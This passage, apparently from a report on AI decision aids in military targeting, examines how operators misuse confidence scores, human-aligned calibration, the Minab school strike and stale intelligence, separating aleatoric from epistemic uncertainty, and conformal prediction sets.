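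Pressure can also contribute to underreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

Overconfidence is hard to notice when errors are rare. Suppose alerts scored 99% are right only 96% of the time, which means four times as many mistakes as the score implies. An operator who checks 25 of these alerts has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. A run of successes may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice significantly more often when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

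In a US Army Research Laboratory position paper, *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe evidence that trust lags behind changes in a system's reliability, and that people adjust their trust less as they gain experience. A crew that has used a system for months in clear weather may therefore react slowly when fog makes its scores too high. They also note that failures affect trust more than successes do, so a crew might reject good alerts for some time after one conspicuous mistake. Most of this evidence comes from systems whose reliability was constant, so it is less certain how quickly people adjust to a real change.

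Feedback can correct both overreliance and underreliance, but operators usually get more of it about the alerts they act on. This makes overconfidence easier to discover in use than underconfidence. An operator who attacks a "tank" and finds a wooden decoy learns that the score was too high, but one who dismisses a real tank because its score was too low may never find out. Learning to correct for overconfidence can still take many cases. In the coloured-dots experiment, most people learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 rounds of immediate feedback, but its error was large and easy to see.

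### How far the results apply to trained crews

A wrong score could affect crews more or less than it affects online volunteers. The volunteers have little at stake (Li and Steyvers paid a bonus of one cent per right answer) and often know little about the task, while crews know their vehicles and can sometimes ask for another look. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that making people's confidence in their own judgment more accurate improved their decisions with an AI and, in some respects, their reliance on it. A crew that knows how good its own judgment is may therefore be better able to overrule a wrong score.

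How people respond to a wrong score also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Cao and colleagues found that people were more willing to raise a false alarm about cancer than to miss a case, while the soldiers in Gardony's study were reluctant to answer "enemy". A score that is ten points too high may therefore do little harm where people already lean toward the safer mistake, but a lot where it removes that caution. Li and colleagues themselves warn that people may behave differently in military and medical settings.

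The direction of the online results probably carries over to crews, since soldiers relied on a displayed estimate and cadets responded to a note about testing, but the size of the effect is unknown. The West Point results suggest that training may protect crews from wrong advice when they can see the target clearly. There is less reason to expect protection when the target is far away or hidden, because the operator has little besides the score to go on. There is also no evidence that training makes people accept more of the right advice.

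Standing orders can matter more than how much an operator trusts the score. Kahn and colleagues point out that military personnel may rely too much on an algorithm because their procedures tell them to. If a unit's rule is to treat every alert above 90% as confirmed, an overconfident score leads to wrong decisions even if the operator is sceptical.

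## Would a perfectly calibrated score be enough?

A perfectly calibrated score would not be enough. It leaves out what the operator knows, people often combine it badly with their own judgment, and it covers only part of what the operator has to decide.

### When a higher score should mean less trust

Suppose a system gives each of 200 vehicles a confidence score of either 60% or 80% for "tank". Before seeing the score, the operator studies the wider scene and doubts any vehicle with no tracks leading to it. The enemy in this area leaves decoys in plain view and hides its real tanks under netting. A clear tank shape without tracks is therefore usually a decoy, but a half-hidden shape without tracks may be a real tank that has stood there for weeks.

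| System's score | Operator's own view | Vehicles | Real tanks | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | Confident | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 80% | Confident | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 vehicles scored 60% are tanks, as are 80 of the 100 scored 80%. The operator's own view is informative too. The best rule is to call every vehicle a tank except those scored 80% that the operator doubts, which gives 152 right answers. But few operators would think of accepting a vehicle they doubt at 60% and rejecting one they doubt at 80%. An operator who trusts a higher score at least as much as a lower one can get at most 142 right, by rejecting every vehicle they doubt.

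Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations in which a rational person can't make the best decisions from calibrated scores. They assume that a rational person who decides to act would still act if the score, or their own confidence, were higher. The problem can arise even if the score is the true probability given everything in the image, because the operator may know things that the image doesn't contain.

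"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. An operator who had seen the table could sensibly follow the better rule, so the theorem applies only to people who read scores in the natural way. That probably includes most operators.

The condition that removes the problem is alignment with the operator's own confidence. With h for that confidence and b for the system's score, both for "tank", it requires

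P(tank | h, b) ≤ P(tank | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Alignment requires that if the operator and the system are both at least as confident about one group of vehicles as about another, the first group contains at least as large a share of tanks as the second. The table violates this condition, because among doubtful vehicles the share of tanks falls from 60% to 20% as the score rises. If alignment holds, the operator can decide optimally with a rule that never trusts a higher score less. If a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none, violations of up to α reduce the points earned per decision by at most 2.5α.

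Multicalibration can produce aligned scores if the developer groups cases by the operator's own level of confidence. In the example, the system would replace the 80% with 20% for a doubtful operator and 95% for a confident one. However, the developer needs labelled cases that include the operator's confidence, and the operator has to enter it before seeing the score, which may be impractical for a soldier who has three seconds to decide.

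### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at existing data from 471 people on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People's confidence rose with the AI's score whatever they had thought beforehand, as the theory assumes. With the score, they did better than people alone on all four tasks, but better than the AI alone on only one, recognising cities, which also had the best alignment. Four tasks that differ in many ways are weak evidence, and the researchers advise treating the result with caution.

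They then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card picked at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

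The AI was calibrated by design. For example, it would give red a score of 46% for both a pile with 24 red cards out of 65 and a pile with 36, because their average is 30 out of 65. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people saw too many red cards from the pile with few and too few from the pile with many, so their own evidence tended to mislead them about which of two piles with the same score had more red cards. The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in a group that saw unbiased cards and 0.10 in a group whose cards exaggerated the truth.

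When people's first guess was not the pile's more common colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 points more likely to switch to it. But these groups also saw different cards, so alignment was not the only difference. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing rounds in which people had started equally well.

A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with scores corrected by multicalibration. The correction cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12, and people chose the better colour about 2 points more often than the least aligned group did. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Better alignment seems to help, but the gain from a correction that a developer could apply was small.

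Alignment may also make a system easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with perfect alignment the best rule is a simple cutoff on the score for each level of the user's own confidence. Someone with four levels of confidence and 12 possible scores needs to learn four cutoffs instead of a separate decision for each of the 48 combinations. Alignment also removes the effect of the number of possible scores on the unavoidable loss during learning, which otherwise grows with the square root of that number.

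In tests on data from the card game and the earlier tasks, a learning algorithm that assumed alignment could still do better when alignment was imperfect. The learners in these tests were simulated. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but operators often don't.

### Should designers exaggerate the score?

If people don't use calibrated scores well, a designer could distort the scores to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this on the same four kinds of task in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

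People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers built a model of this behaviour and used it to find the distortion that should make final answers most accurate. The formula was

log-odds of the displayed score = α × log-odds of the original score + β

If α and β are both 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes.

In new groups of 50 people per task, the exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original scores.

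This seems to contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which inflated scores reduced the benefit of advice. The accuracy of the advice may explain the difference. Vodrahalli's advice on paintings was right about 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Li's AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%. Simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues support this explanation, with a predicted gain of 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate and only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

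Exaggerated scores can mislead users, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, and they say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They gave participants no feedback and assumed that people would not adapt. Operators who get feedback probably would adapt, as people did in the coloured-dots experiment. Once a crew learns that "96%" means 90%, it will discount the number and the benefit will disappear. If the designer then inflates the scores further, the crew will have to relearn what they mean.

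Exaggerating the score also causes trouble outside the crew, where another unit, a commander or a second piece of software may take the 96% literally. Human-aligned calibration avoids this because its scores stay calibrated.

### Experts also combine probabilities badly

Experienced professionals may still use probabilities badly. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various diseases, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

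The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their average performance. The probabilities helped when the AI was very confident but hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt those who were confident. Radiologists did perform better when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make assistance harmful, but ignoring the overlap can. Suppose an operator and a system each start from even odds and conclude that a vehicle has an 80% chance of being a tank. If their evidence is independent, their 4:1 odds multiply to 16:1, or 94%. If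 both rely on the same blurred outline, the combined probability should stay at 80%. An operator who counts the outline twice will be overconfident even though both estimates were calibrated.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is better to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A military that requires a human decision can't give cases to the AI alone, but it could have the operator record a judgment before seeing the score. This would preserve an independent reading, though it wouldn't teach operators how to combine their judgment with the score.

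Operators can also misjudge how reliable their own opinions are. Suppose a calibrated system gives a 75% chance that a vehicle is a tank, and an operator with separate evidence is 90% sure that it is a truck. If tanks and trucks are equally common, combining the two gives a 25% chance of a tank. But if the operator is right only 60% of the time when they feel 90% sure, the chance should be 67%, and overconfidence has led the operator to favor the less likely vehicle.

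Ma and colleagues found that when people predicted others' incomes, mismatches like this were associated with worse use of AI advice. They then tried three ways of correcting people's confidence. Asking people to consider the opposite answer and giving them feedback on their calibration both worked, though people found the first more demanding and liked it less. When people then worked with AI advice, the correction reduced underreliance but not overreliance. Crews who judge their own accuracy well may therefore accept more correct alerts without getting better at rejecting false ones.

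### What "vehicle, 95%" leaves out

Even an operator who combines probabilities perfectly needs information that the score doesn't provide. "Vehicle, 95%" gives the chance that an object in an image is a vehicle, but not the chance that it belongs to the enemy or will still be there when a weapon arrives. Suppose 90% of the vehicles in an area belong to the enemy, and 80% of those stay put long enough. The chance that the weapon finds an enemy vehicle at that spot is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%.

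To decide whether an attack is lawful, a commander has to judge whether the object is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve. Multiplying the score by another number can't replace these judgments.

The US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how much can depend on information outside the image. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. None of the accounts below mentions a confidence score, and there is no public evidence that one caused the strike.

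Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and overuse of Maven contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Drawing on US press coverage, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* that the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

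Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that senior officials ignored warnings about old target data.

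These findings come from officials and press reports, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published its inquiry. In October, it planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is a narrow question. An image model could label a building correctly, with a perfectly calibrated score, and still not indicate who uses the building.

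A calibration test can also miss outdated information if its ground truth comes from the same old records. For example, if a model scores 100 sites at 95% for "military" and a database lists 95 of them as military, the scores look perfectly calibrated. If ten of those 95 sites have since become schools or homes, only 85 are still military, but the error won't show up in the test until someone checks the sites again.

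A display could reduce the risk of misreading by stating what the score covers and how old the information is, as in "vehicle, 95%; image 40 minutes old; owner not assessed". For a building, it could show when someone last confirmed its use. An operator who saw that the last check was ten years ago would have a reason to ask for a new one, even if the score was high.

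## Can a system tell its own ignorance from ambiguity in the data?

A system cannot reliably tell its own ignorance from ambiguity in the data. A score of 50% for "tank" can have two causes. The image may be so blurred that it fits a tank and a truck equally well, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or the model may have learned too little about this kind of vehicle, which they call epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, compares a weather forecaster who is certain that the chance of rain is 50% with one whose best estimate of 20% is shaky because there is little data.

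An operator might want to know the source of the uncertainty because the remedies differ. If the image is ambiguous, the drone can move closer or to a different angle. If the model wasn't trained on that type of vehicle, a sharper picture may not help, and the operator would do better to use a different sensor or ask someone who knows the enemy's equipment.

The cause of uncertainty doesn't always determine the remedy, though. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra information can also reduce ambiguity. Its example is a model that uses only a house's price and size to predict whether the house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and size have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of the difference. Similarly, a thermal camera might help identify an object that is blurred in a daylight image. The 2019 survey also acknowledges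 that the cause may not matter if someone has to decide immediately. The distinction is therefore most useful to operators who have time to take another step before deciding, and a choice of steps to take.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The usual method compares the members of an ensemble. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a set of scores p is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has a score of 1, and 1 bit when two classes each have 0.5. The split is then

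entropy of the average scores = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, their disagreement, is the epistemic part. The table applies this split to a choice between tank and truck. Its last two rows use the three-network examples from the earlier discussion of ensembles.

| Members' scores for "tank" | Average score | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
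|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The first two ensembles would both display "tank, 50%". Each member of the first treats the image as ambiguous, while the members of the second make conflicting predictions, each nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

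The split can't detect a mistake that all the members share. If every member has learned that anything with a turret is a tank, they may all give "tank" 0.99 for a turreted armoured car, and both kinds of uncertainty will be close to zero. A shared weakness can also look like ambiguity. If the members are all too simple to use the shape of the wheels, and each gives "tank" 0.6, the split counts nearly all of that uncertainty as aleatoric, although a better model could identify the vehicle from the same image. Jiménez and Jürgens (2025) argue that many methods miss part of the epistemic uncertainty for this reason.

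### Other ways to estimate the two

Monte Carlo dropout uses the same formula, with repeated runs of one network in place of the ensemble's members.

An evidential network needs only one run. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and each class's score is its share of the total. Evidence of 100 each for tank and truck gives both a score of 0.5, as does evidence of 1 each. The larger amounts are strong grounds for calling the image ambiguous, whereas the smaller amounts provide little basis for any score.

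Distance methods compare the network's internal description of an image with those of the training images. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a version that uses the image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The image is ambiguous if these neighbours are close but half are tanks and half are trucks, and unfamiliar if they are all far away.

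Developers can also train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained one output to predict the model's errors and the other to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement among the people who labelled the data. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. The method needs data that record such ambiguity, but military image collections may rarely have several labels per image.

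### What the benchmarks found

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the first large comparison, and the results were discouraging. They used disagreement among human annotators about each image as the ground truth for aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether a method gave higher values to artificially corrupted photographs than to clean ones.

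For the twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image that was high on one tended to be high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images of the ambiguous kind, which raises epistemic uncertainty about them too. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

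Nearly all methods had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement, and none stood out. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training data, was the best at spotting corrupted photographs. But it was the only method that the researchers had trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. Its values were unrelated to annotator disagreement, as a pure measure of unfamiliarity should be, and had a correlation of just 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues consider pairing two such measures more promising than splitting one number in two.

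Their test of epistemic uncertainty is open to question because the corruptions include blur. A badly blurred photograph is unlike the training data, but it may also be ambiguous, so a high uncertainty value could reflect either.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) changed one cause of uncertainty at a time. It varied the amount of training data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate, and the share of wrong labels, which should affect only the aleatoric one. The aleatoric estimates followed label noise almost perfectly. But the estimates also responded substantially to the wrong cause. The study compared two ways of separating the estimates, and the entropy split did better.

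Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, but that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data) were unreliable on unfamiliar data. This makes sense, since a model that has never learned to recognise a vehicle has no good basis for judging how ambiguous a picture of one is.

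### Newer tests with a better truth

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that correlation alone is a poor test. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, including 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with about 50 labels each. They treated the spread of labels as the true probabilities and measured each model's avoidable error. If 70% of people call an image a tank and 30% call it a truck, the best possible answer, "tank", is wrong 30% of the time. A model that answers "truck" is wrong 70% of the time, so 40 points of its error are avoidable.

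On CIFAR-10, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a 0.87 correlation, because the models made most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images. Correlated estimates of the two parts may therefore be accurate. This weakens the earlier evidence from CIFAR-10, but it less clearly weakens the evidence from ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable correlation separately and by a different method.

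A developer would want separate estimates of ignorance and ambiguity mainly for data on which the true amounts of the two differ. Only two of the datasets Paplhám and colleagues tested were clearly like this, and current methods did badly on both. They scored each method's choice of which images to reject on a scale where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is random. Combining a method's two estimates typically lowered this score by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with its best single estimate. The resulting scores were 0.40 and 0.28.

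They also found that the methods best at spotting unfamiliar images were often not the best at finding avoidable errors. On the CIFAR-10 images, the two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.18 or less. "The model's ignorance" therefore covers more than one thing, and a single number can't measure it.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tables but generated the outcomes from known formulas with known noise, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates were less entangled than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. For an ordinary ensemble, the correlation between them was 0.36, slightly above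 or below the correlation between the true values, depending on how the researchers defined epistemic uncertainty. For one method based on decision trees, the correlation was 1.00, and both estimates ranked the cases in the same order.

These results are for predicting quantities from tables and may not carry over to classifying images. Among image systems, YOLOv8 detectors that track moving people gave the clearest separation. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found that the correlation between their aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between −0.1 and 0.1 in every test. The aleatoric estimate was higher when bounding boxes fitted badly, and the epistemic estimate was lower for larger models. The low correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that both estimates are accurate. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with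 the least entangled estimates were not the ones with the most accurate estimates.

### Is the distinction itself sound?

Some researchers think the problem is in the definitions. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but researchers usually measure it with the disagreement term in the entropy split. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

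An example with decoys illustrates the proof. Suppose an enemy has put either only tanks or only decoys on an island, with equal odds. All the training pictures come from the mainland, where half the objects are decoys regardless of what the enemy did on the island. The correct confidence that an object on the island is a tank is 50%. By the usual measure, all of that uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the enemy's choice would have none. But no number of additional mainland pictures would reduce it, so by the textbook definition it is not epistemic, even though one confirmed identification on the island would remove it.

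One defence is that uncertainty counts as reducible if some data would reduce it, even if more of the same data would not. Young replies that this gives up the textbook definition, because a developer then has to say which data. There are then three kinds of uncertainty instead of two: uncertainty that no data can remove, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. This three-way division supports the operator's reason for wanting a distinction, since it separates cases where more footage from the same source would help from those that need a new source.

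Young's second result, a more serious problem for existing displays, is that ensemble disagreement depends on how the developer trained the members and can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Heiss and colleagues also found in practice that disagreement changes with the learning rate, the batch size and whether each member trains on the same images. Developers usually choose these settings for other reasons, so an operator could see a different "ignorance" figure for the same vehicle after a routine retraining.

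In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including noise in the data, the spread of a model's predictions and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. The entropy split is only an estimate of the last of these and can be badly wrong. They propose starting from the decision and asking how much a particular new observation would reduce the expected loss. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a truck, and a thermal image would identify it correctly 90% of the time. Taking that image cuts the expected error from 50% to 10%, whether the first picture was blurred or the vehicle was new to the model.

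Other researchers defend the distinction. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues argue that it is indispensable and blame its problems on the limits of current mathematics. Alamri and colleagues also defend it, by showing that once a researcher chooses how to penalise errors, formulas for both kinds of uncertainty follow. Competing measures can therefore all be valid for different penalties.

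Alamri and colleagues address a common objection to the entropy split. A model that gives equal weight to every probability of "tank" from 0 to 1 seems to represent complete ignorance, yet the split assigns it only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives equal weight to only 0 and 1 gets a full bit. They reply that the measure is correct because it reflects how far the candidate predictions lie from their average, and 0 and 1 are as far from 0.5 as possible.

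They also reject the complaint that epistemic estimates leave out a model's systematic error. Their formula treats this error as a separate term that compares the model with reality, not as a kind of uncertainty. But they agree that nobody can generally calculate it without knowing the truth. Whatever this error is called, a low epistemic figure doesn't rule out a mistake shared by the whole ensemble. They make a good case for keeping the two concepts, but their argument doesn't make ensemble disagreement a better estimate of either.

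### Has anyone shown both numbers to users?

No published experiment appears to have shown people separate figures for ambiguity and ignorance. Among the closest studies, *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) varied the shape and width of the uncertainty range shown with a model's prediction and measured how closely people followed the model.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 online participants to judge, with a model's help, whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. They compared uncertainty measures, some about the individual prediction and some about the model more generally, and report that the choice of measure influenced participants' behaviour. That is a reason to test a new display before using it, but the result can't show whether people would understand the difference between a model's ignorance and ambiguity in the data, or act on either correctly.

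Neither study let people choose between taking a closer look and turning to another source, which is the choice that makes the distinction useful. A proper test would offer both options and check whether people shown two numbers chose the better option more often than people shown a single score.

### Two numbers, or one and a warning?

The evidence doesn't support showing operators separate scores for the model's ignorance and for ambiguity in the data. The estimates often mix the two, they can change with training settings, and nobody has shown that showing both improves decisions. People already struggle to use one score well, and they could also misread a second.

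The split can still improve the single score without being shown to operators. Heiss and colleagues propose a method that fits two numbers on the calibration set, an ordinary temperature and a factor that stretches or shrinks the differences between the members' logits. Suppose that, for "tank" against "truck", two members have logit differences of 3 and 1. Their average score is 84%. Doubling their distance from the mean gives 4 and 0, and the average score falls to 74%. If both members had started at 2, the score would have stayed at 88%. A single temperature can't lower scores where members disagree without also lowering them where members agree. On text classification, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing corrections, but Heiss and colleagues did not test it on images.

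A "not seen before" warning has more support than a second number, because testers can measure directly how often it catches unfamiliar objects. It also answers a separate question, which is whether an input belongs to the kind of data the model was built for. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue in *Position* that this uncertainty about the domain should count as a third source, alongside the model's ignorance and ambiguity in the data.

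Such a warning can work well for one kind of novelty and fail for another. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wines, then tested whether the epistemic estimates would flag red ones. Distance from the training data separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But when the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data and differed in their combinations of measurements, the AUROC for distance fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The best method, an ensemble, reached only 0.67. A classifier trained to tell red from white reached 0.95, so the measurements did contain enough information to separate them. A distance-based warning might also miss a new vehicle built from familiar parts.

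Most warnings will also be false when new types are rare. The radar classifier discussed earlier would catch about 40% of new vehicle types at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of known ones. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are new types, the operator gets 57 warnings, of which 8 are right, and the other 12 new vehicles get an ordinary score. Among vehicles without a warning, 1.3% are then new types, compared with 2% overall, so the absence of a warning offers little reassurance.

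One calibrated score with a warning is therefore the best supported of the three displays, but only if the warning performs much better than this on the sensor in question. If tests show that it doesn't, the score should appear alone. The warning should say "unlike the training images", which describes what the system measured, rather than "unknown vehicle", which suggests that the system can recognise everything else.

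## Do sets of possible labels serve operators better than one score?

Sets of possible labels sometimes serve operators better than one score, but the evidence is mixed and comes from online volunteers. Instead of "tank, 62%", a system can show "tank or truck", a set built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction. In one trial, people who saw sets labelled hard photographs more accurately than people who saw a single scored answer, but labelled easy distorted photographs less accurately.

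### Building a set step by step

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, works with any trained classifier. Suppose a developer has a calibration set of 99 labelled pictures and accepts a 10% error rate.

1. Run the classifier on each picture and subtract the score of the true label from 1. A tank that scored 0.80 for "tank" gets 0.20, and a truck that scored 0.10 for "truck" gets 0.90.
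2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new picture, show every label whose score is at least 0.15, which is 1 − 0.85.

In this example, the set contains every label that scores at least 0.15. If a new picture scores 0.62 for tank, 0.30 for truck and 0.08 for car, the set is {tank, truck}. Scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 give {tank}, and scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give all three labels. Larger sets therefore mean lower confidence. With many classes, every label may score below 0.15, which leaves the set empty.

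The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 0.90

The coverage guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the 100 pictures (99 old and one new) doesn't affect how likely the data are. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why this is enough in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. If the developer could calculate the new picture's result, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no larger than the 90th-lowest old result and the true label is in the set. If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 91%, by a formula in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024).

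The classifier's scores don't have to be calibrated. If the classifier is poor, the cutoff drops and the sets get longer, but they still contain the true label 90% of the time. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the sets, because it moves the scores and the cutoff together.

### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over new pictures and over the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. A cutoff based on one set of 99 calibration pictures will usually have long-run coverage between about 83% and 95%. With 999 pictures, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

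The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to each case separately. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual picture without further assumptions about the data.

The 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to night images alone either. If four in five images are taken by day, coverage could be 95% by day and 70% by night and still average 90%.

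A coverage guarantee across all sets doesn't apply specifically to sets with one label, which operators are most likely to act on immediately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets have one label, and 510 of those labels are right. If 390 of the other 400 sets contain the true label, overall coverage is 90%, but when an operator sees only one label, such as "tank", it is right 85% of the time. In practice, the gap may be small. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) aimed for 95% coverage and got 96.1% among the roughly 14,000 photographs whose sets had at most one label. A tester can measure coverage for one-label sets like any other hit rate.

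As in other calibration tests, repeated pictures of one object or recordings of one patient don't count as independent cases. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* therefore recommends evaluating coverage per patient, not per cough.

### Coverage by group and under distribution shift

A developer can get 90% coverage at night by calculating a separate cutoff from night pictures alone, but each group then needs its own labelled cases. With nine cases, the cutoff is the largest of the nine results. With eight or fewer, no cutoff is safe, so every set has to list every label. For a rare combination such as fog at night, the display might therefore show all ten vehicle types. That wouldn't help an operator identify the vehicle, but it wouldn't hide the lack of data. Other methods handle overlapping groups, much as multicalibration does for scores, but they also need more data.

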